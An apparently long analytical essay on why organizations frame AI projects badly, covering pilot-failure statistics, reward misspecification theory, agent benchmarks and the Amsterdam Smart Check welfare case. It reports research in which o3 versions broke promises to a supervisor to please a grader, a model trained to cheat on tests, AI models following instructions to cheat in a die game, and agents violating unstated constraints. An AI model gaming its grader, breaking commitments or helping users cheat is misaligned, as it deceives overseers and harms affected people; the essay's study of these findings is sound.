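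Even "a quarter" is uncertain. If the percentages refer to the 52 organizations, about ten ran pilots and two or three succeeded. Three successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The standard for success was also strict, since a tool counted only if users or executives reported a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Wiblin adds that everyone who wrote the report was working on the kind of AI agent technology it recommends as the solution.

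General-purpose tools did much better. Half of the organizations had piloted chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 40% had put them into use. Staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, often without approval. Counts of failed projects leave out this personal use because nobody set up a project. Such use probably includes many good decisions to delegate a task and some bad ones.

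Challapally and colleagues asked executives and frontline users to rate common barriers that stall AI pilots. Unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first, followed by concerns about output quality. The results did not list choosing the wrong task as a barrier, so a framing error would have had to appear under another one. Staff may well refuse a tool because it does the wrong job. One lawyer's firm paid $50,000 for a contract analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT because the tool's summaries were rigid and she could hardly adjust them. Her firm could have recorded this as unwillingness to adopt new tools, when the mistake may have been to assume that lawyers needed a standard summary.

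The report also describes a bias in how companies choose tasks. When executives divided an imaginary $100 between departments, sales and marketing got the largest share, which the report gives as about 50% in one place and about 70% in another. It argues that companies favour sales because results such as email responses are easy to count, and that back-office automation often gives better returns. A vice president of procurement at a pharmaceutical company asked how to justify a tool that helps a team work faster but doesn't directly raise revenue. If this is typical, many companies are delegating too little back-office work to AI because the benefits are hard to measure. But the evidence for higher returns there comes from the same small and loosely described sample.

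In S&P Global's 2025 survey of more than 1,000 companies, 42% said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% the year before. This is a percentage of companies, not projects, so a firm that dropped two of its three pilots counts the same as one that dropped 200 of 300. The rise could mean that companies were choosing worse projects, or that trying an idea had become so cheap that they tried many more and kept only the best. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem* cites another S&P Global finding, that organizations with above-average failure rates were more likely to report failures of communication and targeting than of the technology. "Targeting" may be close to problem framing, but these are companies' explanations of their own failures.

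Generative AI has also improved a great deal since these surveys, so some of the pilots that failed then might work today.

### Forecasts and rehiring surveys

Forecasts are even weaker evidence because they describe projects that haven't finished or haven't started. People often quote them later as results. Gray (2023), advising analytics teams to define the business problem first, wrote that Gartner had "reported" that "through 2022 only 20% of analytic insights will deliver business outcomes". The future tense shows that this was a prediction, but the article used it as a fact about how many projects succeed, even though somebody could have checked it by 2023. Firms like Gartner also sell advice to companies worried about failing, and dramatic numbers help them attract attention.

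The 2026 surveys of employers who rehired people after AI-related layoffs also come mainly from commercial firms, and they are just as hard to interpret. A company may rehire because it delegated too much to AI, because demand grew, or because the original cuts had little to do with AI and were only blamed on it for convenience. A survey that asks only whether a company rehired doesn't distinguish a firm that misjudged its workload, like the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, from one that wants to train future experts, like IBM. It also misses companies that kept people in jobs that AI would have done better.

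### Why no source gives a rate

Most of these studies start with failures and work backwards, so hindsight bias is hard to avoid. A vague goal in a failed project's first memo looks like the obvious cause, even though many successful projects probably began with vague goals too. If 70% of failed projects and 70% of successful ones had unclear goals, a manager could not use unclear goals to predict which projects will fail. Chappidi and Singh collected 23 projects that respondents considered suitable, but their table of factors covers only the 17 that were, or should have been, abandoned.

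Counting failures also leaves out two kinds of framing error. In the first, a system meets its target and stays in use but misses the real goal, as the hospital software did until outside researchers examined it. The second is under-delegation. An office that never considers AI for a task has no project to abandon, so its error can't appear in an incident database or a survey of pilots, however serious it is.

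In both the interviews and the engineering survey, though, people who build AI systems often say that somebody misunderstood the problem. The two groups of researchers worked separately, so their agreement is a good reason to believe that framing errors are common. But this evidence is not enough to put a percentage on them, because both groups asked the same kind of people.

To estimate a rate, researchers would need to draw a random sample of projects when organizations approve them, record each project's goal and the assumptions behind it, and follow every project, including the successful ones. Reviewers who didn't know how a project turned out could then judge whether a flawless system would have met the goal and whether the organization was right to give the task to AI. If they judged 40 of 200 projects to be misframed, the true share would probably be between 15% and 26%. Finding under-delegation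 would take a second sample, drawn from tasks that organizations had left to people.

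## Can a framing error cause misalignment before training begins?

A badly framed project wastes money even if its AI works as ordered. It can also leave an organization with a misaligned system, one that pursues the wrong goal. By the time training starts, people have already decided what the system is for and often what it will be rewarded for, but researchers usually look for the causes of misalignment in training.

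### Three places where the goal can change

The hypothetical benefits office needs correct payments but asks for fraud detection. Call this difference between need and request the request gap.

The supplier then turns the request into something a model can use, which may be a prompt or a training signal such as investigators' past verdicts. The translation gap is the difference between the request and what the model is given, for example between fraud and what investigators called fraud.

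The model may also learn something other than what the signal was meant to teach (the learning gap). If most confirmed frauds in the records came from one branch, the model might learn to recognize that branch's forms. It would score well in training but fail when other branches started using it.

Framing errors create the request gap. They often shape the translation gap too, because the request determines which data look relevant. If the office had said "wrong payments", the supplier might have looked for records of corrected payments, including underpayments, instead of investigators' verdicts.

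The learning gap can appear even when nobody has made a framing error. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two well-known examples. A game-playing system rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a pneumonia classifier learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. The game's designers rewarded what they wanted the system to do, so better framing would not have helped.

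### Requests as incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long studied the difference between what people want and what they write down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, to a contract. An ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop.

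Contracts have gaps because their writers can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Sometimes the parties leave a term open and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. AI designers overlook side effects, save on engineering, want things that no known method can reward, or plan to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

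Contracts work anyway because law and custom supply implied terms. Suppose a vase appears in the path of someone who is paid for each box they carry across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker will walk around the vase, knowing they would be blamed or charged for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over.

That was a fair description of AI in 2018. A current language model would almost certainly know to avoid the vase, but common sense isn't always enough. The boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods. The right action depends on facts about the people involved, which the model may not have.

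The comparison also suggests a remedy for the problem Kerr described, of rewarding one behaviour while hoping for another. If only part of a job is easy to measure, an employer may do better to reward that part less than it could, so that workers don't neglect the rest. For example, a school might pay teachers a fixed salary rather than tie their pay to test scores.

However, incomplete contracts explain the translation gap better than the request gap. A court can add implied terms to a contract to move boxes, but no court would read it as a contract to mend the roof, even if the owner only wanted the boxes moved because the roof was leaking. Similarly, a request can describe a fraud detector completely even though a fraud detector is the wrong system to build.

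### How much harm an omission can do

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that leaving something out of an objective can do unlimited harm under certain conditions. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system receives a fixed objective that counts only some of the attributes and pursues it as far as it can. If the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will have fallen to its minimum.

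That may not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. The stronger result needs two more conditions. Write U(s) for the value of a state s to the person, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the states that resources allow. For every level of value u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

must be compact, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Then, however low a level of value someone names, a low enough minimum guarantees that the system will eventually bring the person down to it. This holds whichever attributes the designer left out.

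Suppose software divides 100 staff hours a day between finding fraud (x) and correcting underpayments (y), so x + y = 100. The office values both, and the first hours spent on each achieve the most, so let the total value be √x + √y. The software is rewarded only for fraud found, which rises with x.

| Hours on fraud | Hours on underpayments | Value to the office |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 11.8 |
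| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

If the office starts with 4 hours on fraud, pursuing the incomplete objective helps at first. Beyond 50 hours, each extra hour on fraud does more harm than good. At 100 hours, the office is worse off than when it started, even though its fraud figures are the best they have been.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the minimum number of hours spent on underpayments. If a rule reserved 25 hours for them, the software would stop at 75 hours on fraud, and the office would still be better off than at the start. Even without the rule, the loss in this example is limited because nobody can work fewer than zero hours. Harm can be unlimited only when something can keep getting worse, such as debts that grow while nobody checks them.

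The theorem also assumes that the system keeps optimizing and that nobody changes its objective. A detector that only scores claims doesn't reassign staff, so the result applies more directly to AI agents that control resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two remedies work in their model. In the first, the system holds the omitted attributes constant, so a suitably chosen objective brings only real gains. In the second, people keep updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for them to react.

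In the example, an extra hour on fraud is initially worth about five times as much as an extra hour on underpayments, so fraud is the right thing to reward. At 50 hours the two are worth the same, and the office should change the objective. But an office that thinks fraud is the whole problem has no reason to check, so a framing error can turn a useful objective into a harmful one.

An objective can also fail by rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple case in which even a small reward for the intermediate step makes it best for the system to stay at that step. Suppose software earns 1 point for each day a fraud case is open and 50 points for correcting the payment, then waits 100 days for another case. Closing each case after a day earns 51 points every 101 days, or about half a point a day, while never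 closing the case earns one point a day.

### Vague goals and dishonest requests

Those omissions were accidents, but people may also keep a request vague because it suits them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which people reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it for them.

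| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think people cheated more when the way they gave instructions caused them less moral discomfort. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

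The number of options may explain part of the drop. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time, compared with 33% for the three sets of examples. But the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, so vagueness probably did increase cheating, though the 15% figure may overstate the effect.

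The machine itself doesn't seem to have tempted people to cheat. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, a similar share to the group that wrote rules. They asked for about the same amount of cheating from human and AI agents. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, however, people asked AI agents to cheat slightly more than human agents.

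Across the two experiments, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The four AI models followed about 60% to 95%. These models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now out of date, so current models may comply at quite different rates.

The stakes in the die game were a few cents, so we can't tell from it how managers behave. But it suggests how an instruction such as "maximize recoveries" could lead to improper debts without anyone ordering them. If software replaces the clerks who might have refused, the organization also loses a safeguard that probably never appeared in its procedures.

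### What prompts leave out

Many organizations now write a prompt instead of training a model, and the prompt becomes the specification. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models meet requirements that a prompt doesn't mention. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and they checked whether the answers met the other half as well.

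In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models were good at guessing formatting requirements (70.7%) but poor at guessing conditional ones (22.9%), which apply only in some situations. For example, a travel adviser should mention visas only for trips abroad. Much of the unstated judgment in office work is also conditional.

Models that correctly guessed unstated requirements didn't always do so after an update. When a newer version replaced an older one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. But stating every requirement in one prompt also caused problems. The models followed single requirements 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o's rate was 85.0% when a prompt contained 19. Current models are much better at following long instructions, so this problem has probably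 lessened.

Agents that act on a request can do more damage than a chatbot that leaves out a visa warning. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks. Some versions of the tasks left out the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files were off limits). The study combined five recent models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and information. The table shows the averages.

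| What the instructions left out | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing, and a manager would notice that. Without the constraints, they finished as often as usual but almost always broke the rules. The test was harsh because it gave the agents tools that broke the unstated rules, then penalized them for using those tools. A new employee might have made some of the same mistakes.

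An employee might also have asked for clarification. Agents did so in only about 9% to 11% of runs with incomplete or ambiguous instructions under three of the four harnesses, and in 27% under the fourth. Agents have little reason to ask about a constraint if nothing suggests that it exists. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received complete instructions, the success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

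The newest models don't often ask users questions either. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Across all models, only 24% of questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

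A user's answers can also mislead the agent. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. With the original request, the agent asked nothing and succeeded.

A correct result can hide the fact that the agent guessed. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which an agent successfully handled an ambiguous request to choose an item on a website. In 69 of them, the agent picked the right item while at least one other item was still plausible. An office that checked only the results would conclude that its instructions were clear.

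Part of the problem is that models don't always act on the ambiguity they notice. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites research in which models could often identify an ambiguity when asked about it, yet answered directly. Training can change this. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that led an agent to ask about 85.6% of vague instructions in one test.

Asking questions can help a great deal when the other person knows the answer. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks from freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of them from the client's first request alone, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that could ask questions, completing 67%.

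The simulated client answered from a complete and fixed list of requirements. AM-Bench also judged every version of a task against the same intended result. These tests therefore measure how well agents close the translation gap, but not whether they would notice that a client had asked for the wrong software.

### Models that side with the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and the model may learn to aim for high scores instead of what its developers want. This is hard to detect because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two aims by changing what a model believed.

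Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its work.

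The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

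OpenAI didn't release these versions, and the trend was weak or uncertain in some of the coding tests. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because they drew its attention to honesty. Even so, the results are good evidence of a learning gap that framing can't explain, because the documents stated plainly what the leadership wanted and the late version usually followed the grader anyway.

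Framing still affects how much harm a model does if it seeks the grader's approval. Such a model will behave well for as long as it expects to be graded, provided the grader rewards what the organization needs. If the grader counts only fraud, the model has a reason to find fraud whether or not payments become more accurate.

A badly chosen test might even strengthen a model's tendency to do what it believes the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader's preferred coding style shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 showed a smaller increase, from 2 points to 15. These models were deliberately trained to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often a careless test would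 have this effect in an ordinary project.

### Can a more capable model repair the framing?

There is a good case that a capable model can catch a framing error. Capable models already fill in much of what a request leaves implied, and they have a lot of information about how organizations fail. If the benefits office asked a current model to design a fraud detector, its reply might well include a warning that honest mistakes also cause wrong payments. For the real British department, it could include the published figures as evidence. The managers would then know within minutes that their request covered only part of the problem.

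A model can't look up facts that nobody recorded. For example, there may be no record that investigators get through only half of their queue, or that staff quietly waive a rule that produces absurd results. A more capable model can generate better questions, but someone who knows the answers has to be there to reply.

The model may also lack the authority to change the goal. Suppose the supplier has a contract to build a fraud detector, but its model works out that warning claimants before they go over the earnings limit would prevent more wrong payments. If the model built a warning system without telling anyone, the office would have good reason to object, even if the model was right. It should explain the problem and let the office decide. But its explanation may only reach a programmer at the supplier who can't change the contract.

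Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A manager who approves every goal the model suggests, without knowing enough to question any, keeps only formal authority. The framing might improve, but the organization would no longer be choosing its own goals.

Greater capability can also make a bad objective more harmful. In the staffing example, better software would reach 100 hours on fraud sooner. A model that fills every small gap in a request may produce such polished work that nobody asks whether the office needed it.

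More capable models will probably close much of the translation gap. They can help with the request gap if they have the relevant facts and if the people who set the goal listen to them. It would be unwise to expect capability alone to close the learning gap, because the late version of o3 followed the grader more than the early one did.

### Is "misalignment" the right word?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant people, and they include unfair algorithms. By that definition, a flawless fraud detector is misaligned if claimants need correct payments and it is rewarded only for finding fraud. One advantage of this broad definition is that it includes people who had no say in the request. Another is that a developer can't dismiss a foreseeable harm by saying the customer ordered it.

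The disadvantage of a broad definition of misalignment is that it puts very different faults under one name. If managers ask for the wrong thing and get it, retraining the model to follow their instructions more closely won't help. Calling the system misaligned may also direct blame and research money towards the model when the mistake was in the request. A narrower definition, based on whether the system does what the people it serves intend, makes it easier to see who has to change what.

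The narrower definition still requires deciding whose intentions count. In the tax experiment, the money that people kept back should have gone to the Red Cross. A model that hid income on request was aligned with its user, and the problem was the user's goal of keeping money from the charity.

People can also intend two things that conflict. The benefits managers want fewer wrong payments, and they want a fraud detector because they believe it will achieve this. If they would drop the detector after learning the facts, it seems fair to say that the system doesn't serve their real intention. If they would keep it because they care mainly about fraud, the system is aligned with them, and claimants have a political disagreement with the office.

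Whether the hospital software that predicted costs was misaligned depends on what the hospital wanted it to do. If the hospital wanted to find its sickest patients, the software was misaligned because its makers had chosen cost as the target before they trained the model. But the software did what the hospital intended if the main goal was to identify its most expensive patients.

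## Can organizations catch framing errors before they build or buy?

Organizations can look for framing errors before they spend much money, and most of the checks are cheap. There is much less evidence that these checks change organizations' decisions.

### Six checks on a plan to sort letters

Suppose a council receives 1,000 letters and emails a week. About 50 are urgent, such as one from a family with no heating in January. The council wants AI to sort the messages by urgency, so that residents with urgent problems get help within one working day.

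An organization could start by observing the work. If it wants AI to sort incoming letters, for example, someone could sit with the clerks who sort them now and ask about the last few that were hard to place. This mainly guards against over-delegation, because it can reveal hidden judgment. A clerk may treat a polite note about damp as urgent because she remembers two earlier letters from the same family. Software that reads each letter separately would miss this, although software with access to the family's file might notice it more reliably than the clerk. Observation can also reveal under-delegation, for instance if the clerks spend an hour a day copying addresses into a database. The UK Government (2025) recommends early observation in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, partly so that a team has a baseline to compare its results with.

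Writing down domain assumptions can show that the council is solving the wrong problem. The plan assumes that the repairs team deals with urgent letters first. Suppose a letter waits one day for a clerk to sort it and six more for the repairs team, which takes letters in order of arrival. Instant, perfect sorting would then cut the wait only from seven days to six. To help residents within a day, the team would also have to change the order in which it handles letters.

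Somebody who knows the repairs team has to see that assumption to correct it. In the survey by Kalinowski and colleagues, people most often documented requirements in interactive notebooks, the files in which data scientists write and run code. A repairs manager is unlikely to read these files.

To avoid measuring the wrong thing, the council can compare several target variables. One option is how quickly staff answered each letter, though they may rush to answer a councillor's complaint about parking. Another is whether the resident had to write again. The council could ask a housing officer and a social worker to rate 500 old letters for urgency, then see which measure comes closest to their ratings. With a language model, it may not need a target variable, but it will have to define "urgent" in the prompt. It can test definitions such as "someone could come to harm within two days" and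 "the council could miss a legal deadline" in the same way.

The council should also test an alternative without AI, in case the problem doesn't need it. For two weeks, its online contact form could include a box to tick if anyone is in danger or has no heating or water. Some people would tick it for minor problems such as a missed bin collection, and the form wouldn't help anyone who writes on paper. But the council would learn how much more AI offers than a change that costs almost nothing.

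A parallel run compares AI and staff on the same cases, so it can reveal both over-delegation and under-delegation. For four weeks, the AI labels every letter while the clerks sort as usual, without seeing the labels. Suppose the clerks, the AI or both mark 300 of the 4,000 letters as urgent, and experts confirm that 180 of them are. The AI found 170 of those and the clerks found 150. Both may have missed others, so the experts also read a random tenth of the remaining 3,700 letters. If they find two urgent ones, the council can estimate that both missed about 20, though the true number could be anywhere from 2 to about 70.

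A parallel run can't show how clerks will behave once they see the labels. They may stop reading letters that the AI labels routine. The run can also change how some letters are handled, because somebody has to act if the experts find an urgent letter that the clerks missed.

Finally, the council can set a stopping rule in advance, which makes it harder to ignore the results of the other checks. It might agree to stop if the AI misses more urgent letters than the clerks do, or if urgent cases still wait more than a day. It also needs a rule for going ahead, such as adopting the AI by 1 March if it does better on both counts. Otherwise, nervous managers can keep extending the trial. A decision to stop should include a date for testing newer models.

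Comparing target variables has changed at least one real product. After researchers did this for hospital software that predicted costs, its maker replaced the target. The evidence for observing the work or writing down assumptions is mainly past failures that these checks might have prevented.

### Lists of questions and concerns

*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) turns some of these checks into questions for US public agencies deciding whether to go ahead with an AI proposal. The researchers contacted 19 agencies, and four took part, along with three community advocacy groups. From November 2022 to June 2023, they worked with 7 agency leaders, 7 developers and analysts, 7 frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Participants suggested questions before seeing other people's, then commented on the combined list.

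The guidebook has 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal matters, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency will run the system. One question is what evidence there is that the problem exists and that technology could solve it. For another, which is close to the flawless-system test, the group imagines that the tool improves its target outcome perfectly, then discusses what problems this might create elsewhere.

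A developer in the study described a proposal that would have failed that test. Agency leaders wanted a model to find fraud in cases where nobody suspected it. The developer realized the model would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate, and felt the leaders saw it as "this cool thing we could do".

In the suggested process, a facilitator chooses the topic and invites the people who should discuss it. They work through a shorter list of questions, such as 19 of the 52 on goals. The facilitator then writes a recommendation that includes the main arguments against it, and the agency publishes the report and invites comments. An early version required everyone to agree before the project could go ahead, but participants considered this impractical. They were probably right, though without that rule an agency can record a caseworker's objection and proceed anyway. Some frontline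 workers wanted to meet separately first because they expected objecting in front of managers to be daunting.

Participants judged the questions important, but the study didn't test whether using them changes an agency's decision. Kawakami and colleagues call for research on how well the guidebook works in practice, and the agencies planned to try it. The project's website, *Situate AI Guidebook*, labels version 1 a work in progress.

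Discussion can change people's minds without improving the decision. *Better Together?* (2024) studied novices who discussed public AI systems in groups. In one group, three people switched from "No" to "Yes" after receiving explanations of the system. Some participants avoided disagreement and followed the others. The paper suggests that having somebody argue the opposite side might have helped.

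A different approach is to ask people which tasks they would hand over. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed four factors in this choice: people's motivation to do a task themselves, its difficulty, the risk involved and their trust in AI. They surveyed people about 100 tasks taken from academic papers, the media and everyday life. Respondents showed little desire to give AI full control and strongly preferred designs in which AI assists a person who leads.

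These factors are reasonable topics for a meeting, but the survey measured preferences, not organizations' decisions or their results. Preferences may also have changed since 2019 as AI has improved. In the letters case, residents might trust a clerk more than software even if the clerk misses more urgent letters. The council would have to take that distrust seriously, but it isn't evidence that the clerk does the job better.

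PerSpecML is a method for specifying systems that use machine learning. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team uses it to work through 59 concerns under five headings: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) reports that the total has since risen to 60. With PerSpecML, the council's team would have to state what better sorting should achieve, who labels the training letters and what happens when the model is wrong.

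Villamizar and colleagues tried PerSpecML in two university courses, with practitioners and in two case studies at a large Brazilian e-commerce company. Participants found it easier and more useful as the researchers revised it. The researchers also concluded that it revealed important components that would otherwise have been missing from the specifications, but a team can still write a better specification for a system it shouldn't build.

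Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, added an early feasibility stage. They used PerSpecML in an online fraud protection project with the Brazilian cybersecurity company EXA. Before full development, the team examined whether the data and candidate models were good enough, and the method includes checkpoints for stopping weak projects early. The developers, the project lead and EXA's business owner found the approach useful, including for judging feasibility, but still had trouble estimating how much work the machine learning would take. The evaluation mostly measured how useful people found the method. Marcos Kalinowski worked on both papers, so an independent test would be worth having.

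### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a proposal far more thoroughly than most organizations do. Its welfare department built Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that deserved further investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organization, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025).

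The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants while rejecting a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. The model scored each application using 15 pieces of information, none of which explicitly stated the applicant's gender or ethnic background. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city chose a type of model that people can inspect, and it brought in academics and consultants.

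It first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' process had different biases, such as wrongly selecting women more often than men.

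How unfair the original model looked depended on the measure, as the figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained show.

| Measure for the original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

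By the third measure, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants. If two groups differ in the share of their applications that deserve investigation, an imperfect model generally can't equalize all these measures at once. The city chose to equalize the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

To reduce the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other cases. When the city tested the new model, the gap had almost disappeared, but the model had become less fair to full-time parents by one measure.

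From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all incoming applications. New biases appeared. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. In late November the city announced it was shelving the project.

(These figures have some weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself, and it couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.)

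### Did the checks work in Amsterdam?

Amsterdam's process worked in one important way. The city wrote down what it wanted, tried the system for three months and stopped when it didn't deliver. It had promised in its public register of algorithms to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. Michigan, by contrast, let MiDAS decide fraud cases for almost two years.

But the city learned this late, after what the Pulitzer Center calls a vast amount of time and money, and real applicants faced unnecessary investigations during the pilot. Some warning signs were visible earlier. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. An office can calculate the effect of such a gap before it runs a pilot. For example, a model that flags 70% of the cases that deserve investigation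 and 30% of the rest would flag 50% of all cases if half deserve it. If only 7% do, it would still flag about 33%, nearly five times as many as the caseworkers.

The target variable was also doubtful. The city acknowledged that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. A model that perfectly reproduced caseworkers' past judgments would repeat their mistakes, so it could hardly do much better than them except in speed or consistency.

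The city consulted a council of welfare recipients, the people the system would affect, and they also sharply criticized the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city went ahead anyway. Their criticism doesn't prove that the project was misframed, but consultation can't catch a framing error if nobody is prepared to stop the project in response.

The city also arguably stopped too soon. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low and that raising it would easily have reduced the number of people flagged. A higher cutoff would normally also mean that a larger share of the flagged cases deserved investigation, so the model might have performed better than it did in the pilot. The new biases would have been harder to fix. The city would also have learned more by running Smart Check alongside the caseworkers' screening. Because Smart Check completely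 replaced that screening during the pilot, the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

The flawless-system test wouldn't have ruled out Smart Check, since a perfect detector would have met the city's stated aims. Most of the city's responsible-AI work aimed to make the model fair, and the city did this carefully. Less of it examined whether the labels were a sound target or whether a simpler change, such as a form that caught common mistakes, would have prevented some incorrect applications. The Amsterdam case is good evidence that a live pilot can stop a bad system, but the city could have found some of these problems with simple arithmetic.

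Dutch guidance has since moved in this direction. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a guide that the research organization helped write with government, universities and civil society groups. Cor Veenman, a TNO scientist, said an unbiased algorithm has also failed if it delivers no results.

### A registry tool that stayed near 80%

In October 2026, *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Nebraska Medicine, a health system in Omaha, had stopped testing an AI tool for its cancer registry because the tool's accuracy had levelled off near 80%. The decision shows that organizations sometimes drop a pilot because the results aren't good enough, without a scandal or a court case.

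Whether 80% accuracy is too low depends on how staff check and correct the tool's output. Suppose a registrar takes 20 minutes to complete a record by hand and 12 minutes to check one that the AI has completed, and has to redo the 20% that are wrong. Each record then takes an average of 12 + 0.2 × 20 = 16 minutes, a fifth less than by hand. If checking took 16 minutes, the AI would save no time. But if the tool could identify 30% of records that contained nearly all its mistakes, staff could complete those by hand and accept the rest without checking them, saving about 70% of their time.

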